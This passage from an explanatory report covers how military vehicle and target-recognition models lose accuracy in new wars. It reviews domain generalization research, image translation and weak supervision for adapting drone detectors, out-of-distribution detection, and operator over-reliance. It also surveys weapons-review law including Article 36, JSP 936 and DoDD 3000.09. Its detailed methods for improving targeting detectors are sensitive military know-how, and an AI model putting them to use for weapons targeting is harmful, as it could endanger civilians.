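Test data also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a company submits twenty versions of a detector and keeps the one with the best score, it has partly fitted the detector to the test, even though it never saw the test footage. Brown and colleagues recommend using new test data at each milestone. They also recommend that developers predict their model's test score in advance, since a large gap between prediction and result suggests overfitting. A buyer could ask the company to predict how its model will score on data from a new country, which would show whether the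 company understands the model's limits.

### Training on several environments

When developers train on several environments so that a model will work in one it has never seen, researchers call it domain generalization. The simplest way is to pool all the data and minimize the average error. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and three colleagues proposed an alternative, invariant risk minimization, which discourages a model from using cues whose reliability changes between environments. If R_e is the model's error in war e, its practical version minimizes the sum over all training wars of

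R_e + γ(dR_e/ds)²

Here s is a number, normally 1, that multiplies all the model's scores, and dR_e/ds is how quickly the error in war e would change if s moved slightly from 1. The number γ sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose a model relies on the background, which matches the label 95% of the time in one war and 60% in another. If the model relies on it equally in both, it will be overconfident in the second war, where lowering s would reduce the error, so it incurs a penalty. A cue that is equally reliable in both wars incurs no penalty once the model relies on it by the right amount.

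Arjovsky and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. They mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so a model using only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. A model trained the ordinary way scored about 17% on the test, and one trained with the new method scored about 67%.

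In 2020 two of the four inventors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, built DomainBed, which compares such methods on seven collections of images by holding out one environment at a time for testing. One collection has photographs of wild animals from cameras at different locations, a problem similar to the military one. They tuned every method's settings with the same effort, and none beat carefully done ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. Earlier papers had often compared a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one, or had not explained how the settings were chosen.

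Invariant risk minimization may struggle with war footage for two reasons. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simplified setting, the method needs more training environments than there are accidental features to rule out, and war footage has many such features but few environments. The penalty also doesn't prevent a model from identifying each war by its scenery and relying on the background only where it is reliable, because such a model has the right confidence in both training wars.

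Newer methods have done somewhat better. In 2021, for example, Junbum Cha and colleagues beat ordinary training by a few points on five of the DomainBed collections by averaging a model's internal numbers over many moments in its training. The gain is useful and takes little extra computation, but it is much smaller than the drop in detectors' performance in unfamiliar surroundings.

In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (September 2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues measured those losses for a current vehicle detector trained on infrared drone pictures from three collections. Its average precision was 63.3% on held-out pictures from those collections, 50.8% on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6% on a fifth, which drones had filmed from a much lower height. About 95% of the source pictures came from one collection, so the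 training data were less varied than three sources suggest.

### Adapting a model to a new place

Pictures from the new setting can recover part of such a loss. Infrared footage of a new region may be scarce, while ordinary colour footage is easier to get. Eker and colleagues, who work at the Dutch institute TNO, therefore trained image generators on matching pairs of colour and infrared pictures, and used them to turn colour pictures from the two new collections into artificial infrared ones. They added the results to the detector's training data and tested it on real infrared pictures:

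| Pictures added from the new setting | Similar viewpoint | Much lower viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 25.6% |
| Colour | 57.1% | 30.1% |
| Greyscale | 59.3% | 33.7% |
| Artificial infrared, best version | 60.1% | 40.6% |
| Greyscale and artificial infrared, best version | 62.4% | 41.6% |
| Real infrared | 67.5% | 52.3% |

Removing the colour alone recovered about half of the possible gain in the first new setting and 30% in the second. Eker and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from showing the detector the new scenes, including vehicle size and viewing angle. Realistic heat patterns improved results more where the new setting was less familiar.

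The last row also helps show how much of each drop came from unfamiliar pictures and how much from harder ones. With real infrared pictures to train on, the detector did better in the first new setting than it had in its original one, so unfamiliarity explains the whole initial drop there. In the second new setting it reached only 52.3%, so about 11 of the 38 points it had lost probably reflect harder pictures.

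Artificial pictures can also make a detector worse. One generator sometimes moved the vehicles while changing their appearance, so the boxes from the colour pictures no longer fitted, and the detector scored 4.5 points lower in both settings than it did with no new pictures. A colour picture also doesn't show whether an engine is running, so a generator adds heat patterns it learned elsewhere. A detector trained on its pictures could still fail on a tank that has stood cold all night. The method also needs labels, because the team reused the boxes that people had drawn and checked for the new collections.

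Labels that take less work to produce can be enough to adapt a detector to a new place. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, adapted car detectors from images of New Zealand to images of Utah. They had the position of every car in the New Zealand images, but for Utah they used only labels showing whether each image contained a car.

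They first trained an existing image generator further on pictures from both places. They then used it to produce artificial pictures of Utah, and located the cars in them from the generator's attention maps, which show which parts of a picture correspond to the word "car". Finally, they trained a new detector on these pictures and positions. Average precision rose by between 6 and 16 points for all four types of detector they tried. The best detector went from 62.9% to 75.4%.

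The labels were simple, but the Utah training set has 2.1 million small pictures, fewer than 1% of which contain a car. An army could sort pictures this way faster than it could draw boxes around vehicles, but it might still not finish in the first weeks of a war. Fang's team also worked with civilian cars that were seen from directly above at a fixed resolution and that nobody was trying to hide.

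Fang and colleagues tested five methods of adapting a detector to Utah without labels from there, starting first from aerial pictures of New Zealand and then from another collection. In nine of the ten cases, the adapted detector scored lower than the same type of detector with no adaptation. These methods are meant to make the two places look alike to the model, but they can match the wrong things, such as cars in one place with sheds in the other. An army that uses such a method therefore still needs at least enough labels to check whether it helped.

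Large pretrained detectors, which find whatever object a user names, did worst. Three of them scored between 8.7% and 17.9% in Utah with no further training. These models date from 2022 to 2024 and were trained on few aerial images, so newer ones may do much better. But pretraining alone does not solve the problem. The detector TNO tested in 2026 was also built on a large pretrained network, and it still lost more than half its score in the less familiar setting.

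Local labels remain the most reliable remedy, and the only one discussed here that addresses concept shift. In Mariupol, retraining on a few thousand local buildings worked for one network.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A model can also be safer without being more accurate if it detects inputs that are too different from its training data (out-of-distribution detection) and declines to answer (abstention). Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model from those that developers add around it. A common type of added detector measures how far a new input lies from the training examples in the model's internal representation. Other methods track gradual change across a stream of inputs, which can reveal a change of season even when no single picture looks unusual.

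Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 vehicles in a new war. It correctly classifies 90% of the 700 that resemble its training data and 50% of the 300 that don't, so its overall accuracy is 78%. A check for unfamiliar inputs flags 80% of the unfamiliar vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones. People then have to judge the 310 flagged vehicles, and the detector classifies the other 690 with about 87% accuracy.

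Now suppose that 200 of the familiar-looking vehicles are motorcycles, which soldiers rode in the old war and civilians ride in the new one, so the model is right about only 10% of them. The check still passes 90% of the motorcycles, the same share as for tanks, because they look exactly as they did before. Accuracy on the vehicles the model answers for falls to about 66%, with no sign of it on the screen. Abstaining when confidence is low doesn't help, because the model's confidence about motorcycles comes from the old war's data. A check that uses only the inputs can't detect this kind of change, which is called concept shift.

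Checking a few cases can show whether a pattern from the old war still holds. If 90% of motorcycles near the front were military in the old war and that share had not changed, a random sample of ten from the new war would include five or fewer military ones only about once in 600 tries. A sample with one or two would be strong evidence that motorcycles no longer indicated military use as reliably. Learning who was riding them is harder, and may take hours of watching or a report from the ground.

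An unfamiliar input can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues warn against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". They also warn against treating a high score on spotting unfamiliar inputs as proof that a system is safe. With current methods, unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data are much harder to spot than very different ones. These methods are therefore less likely to flag a new ambulance variant that shares its chassis with a military truck than to flag a camel.

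Abstaining is useful only if the system can then do something safe. A drone that abstains in its last seconds of flight has to turn away or crash somewhere, and an interceptor that abstains may let a Shahed through. Hodge's team recommends planning for this from the start of the design and setting a measurable target, such as the share of unfamiliar inputs the system must catch at a given rate of false alarms.

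### Do operators notice when a model gets worse?

Armies often count on a human operator to catch a model's errors, but people may trust a model more where it is least reliable. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin ran a randomized experiment on how people use a model's advice under covariate shift. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in that experiment relied on the model more for unfamiliar data than for data like its training set, although it was less accurate on the unfamiliar data. One possible reason is that unfamiliar cases are also hard for people, who then look for help.

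Chiang and Yin reduced this over-reliance by making people aware that the model might perform worse on some data. Showing them charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to help. A plain warning that nobody has tested this model in this country may therefore do more good than a detailed display, though neither study involved soldiers or targeting. Lai and colleagues cite another experiment, by Liu and colleagues, suggesting that people working with a model are more likely to outperform the model alone on unfamiliar data, because the model does worse there.

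People can also decide in advance where to trust a model. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues, 240 online workers wrote rules for which social media comments an abuse-detection model should judge. When the model had trained on comments from the same community, the rules made its reports more accurate than the model's alone, and more accurate than those from the same kind of keyword rules without a model. When it had trained on different comments, the rules still improved it, but people did better using keyword rules without a model.

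A commander could similarly allow a detector to report only main battle tanks on open ground. Officers can write such a rule before a mission, when they have time to think. But the experiment suggests that good rules may not be enough when conditions differ too much from the model's training data, so the army should also compare using the model with doing without it.

### Who has to test again when the war changes?

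Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Denmark, Ukraine and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules. Article 36 does not specify how to test a weapon or how accurate it must be, and states do not have to publish their reviews.

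The words "some or all circumstances" give lawyers a reason to ask where a weapon will be used. If its ability to tell soldiers from civilians depends on a model trained in Ukraine, evidence from Ukraine covers only similar circumstances. But the duty to review applies to new weapons, and a weapon does not become new because a different war begins. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews recommends repeating them when someone modifies a weapon. On a narrow reading, an army that retrains its model for a new war would therefore need another review, but an army that keeps using the old model, which is probably more dangerous, would not.

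Britain carries out Article 36 reviews, and in November 2024 its defence ministry added rules for AI in a directive called JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The directive covers governance, development and assurance over an AI system's whole life, so checks should continue after a system enters service. It is a general framework and does not set a pass mark for a target-recognition model in a new country. Britain and Ukraine would have to agree on pass marks for Avengers Labs models as part of the "joint assurance" they have promised.

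The American rules deal more directly with a change of setting. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. As Lawfare points out, it determines which weapons need an extra review by senior officials but does not ban any type. Those reviews take place before formal development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its intended operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from the original's. Changes to the system after its initial operational tests, including those that result from machine learning, also call for further testing.

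This clause could require a new review for an autonomous weapon moved from Ukraine to the Taiwan Strait, even if nobody had changed its software. But officials have to judge what counts as a substantial difference, and they can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. A waiver is most likely at the start of an unexpected war, when an old model is also most likely to be wrong. Weapons that only follow a target chosen by an operator are generally exempt from senior review. The directive covers weapons, so it may not apply to a model that only maps damage or recommends targets to a commander. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders can't judge how well the reviews work in practice.

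These rules are now in doubt. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Gallego (2026), a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to the defence secretary, quotes the memorandum's aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asks what would protect troops and civilians if the new version shortened testing. He points out that the 2023 procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate only within a limited area and resist manipulation by an enemy. With less testing, a drop in a model's accuracy in a new setting would be more likely to go unnoticed, though a faster process could also help an army field a retrained model sooner.

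The scope of the new version may matter as much as its tests, because a narrower definition of an autonomous weapon would let more models skip senior review, however strict that review remained. People still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Congress may also intervene, since a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026 (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today).

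The Pentagon's deadline for the update was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the department has finished it, or whether a new version would still require another review when a weapon moves to a different operating environment.
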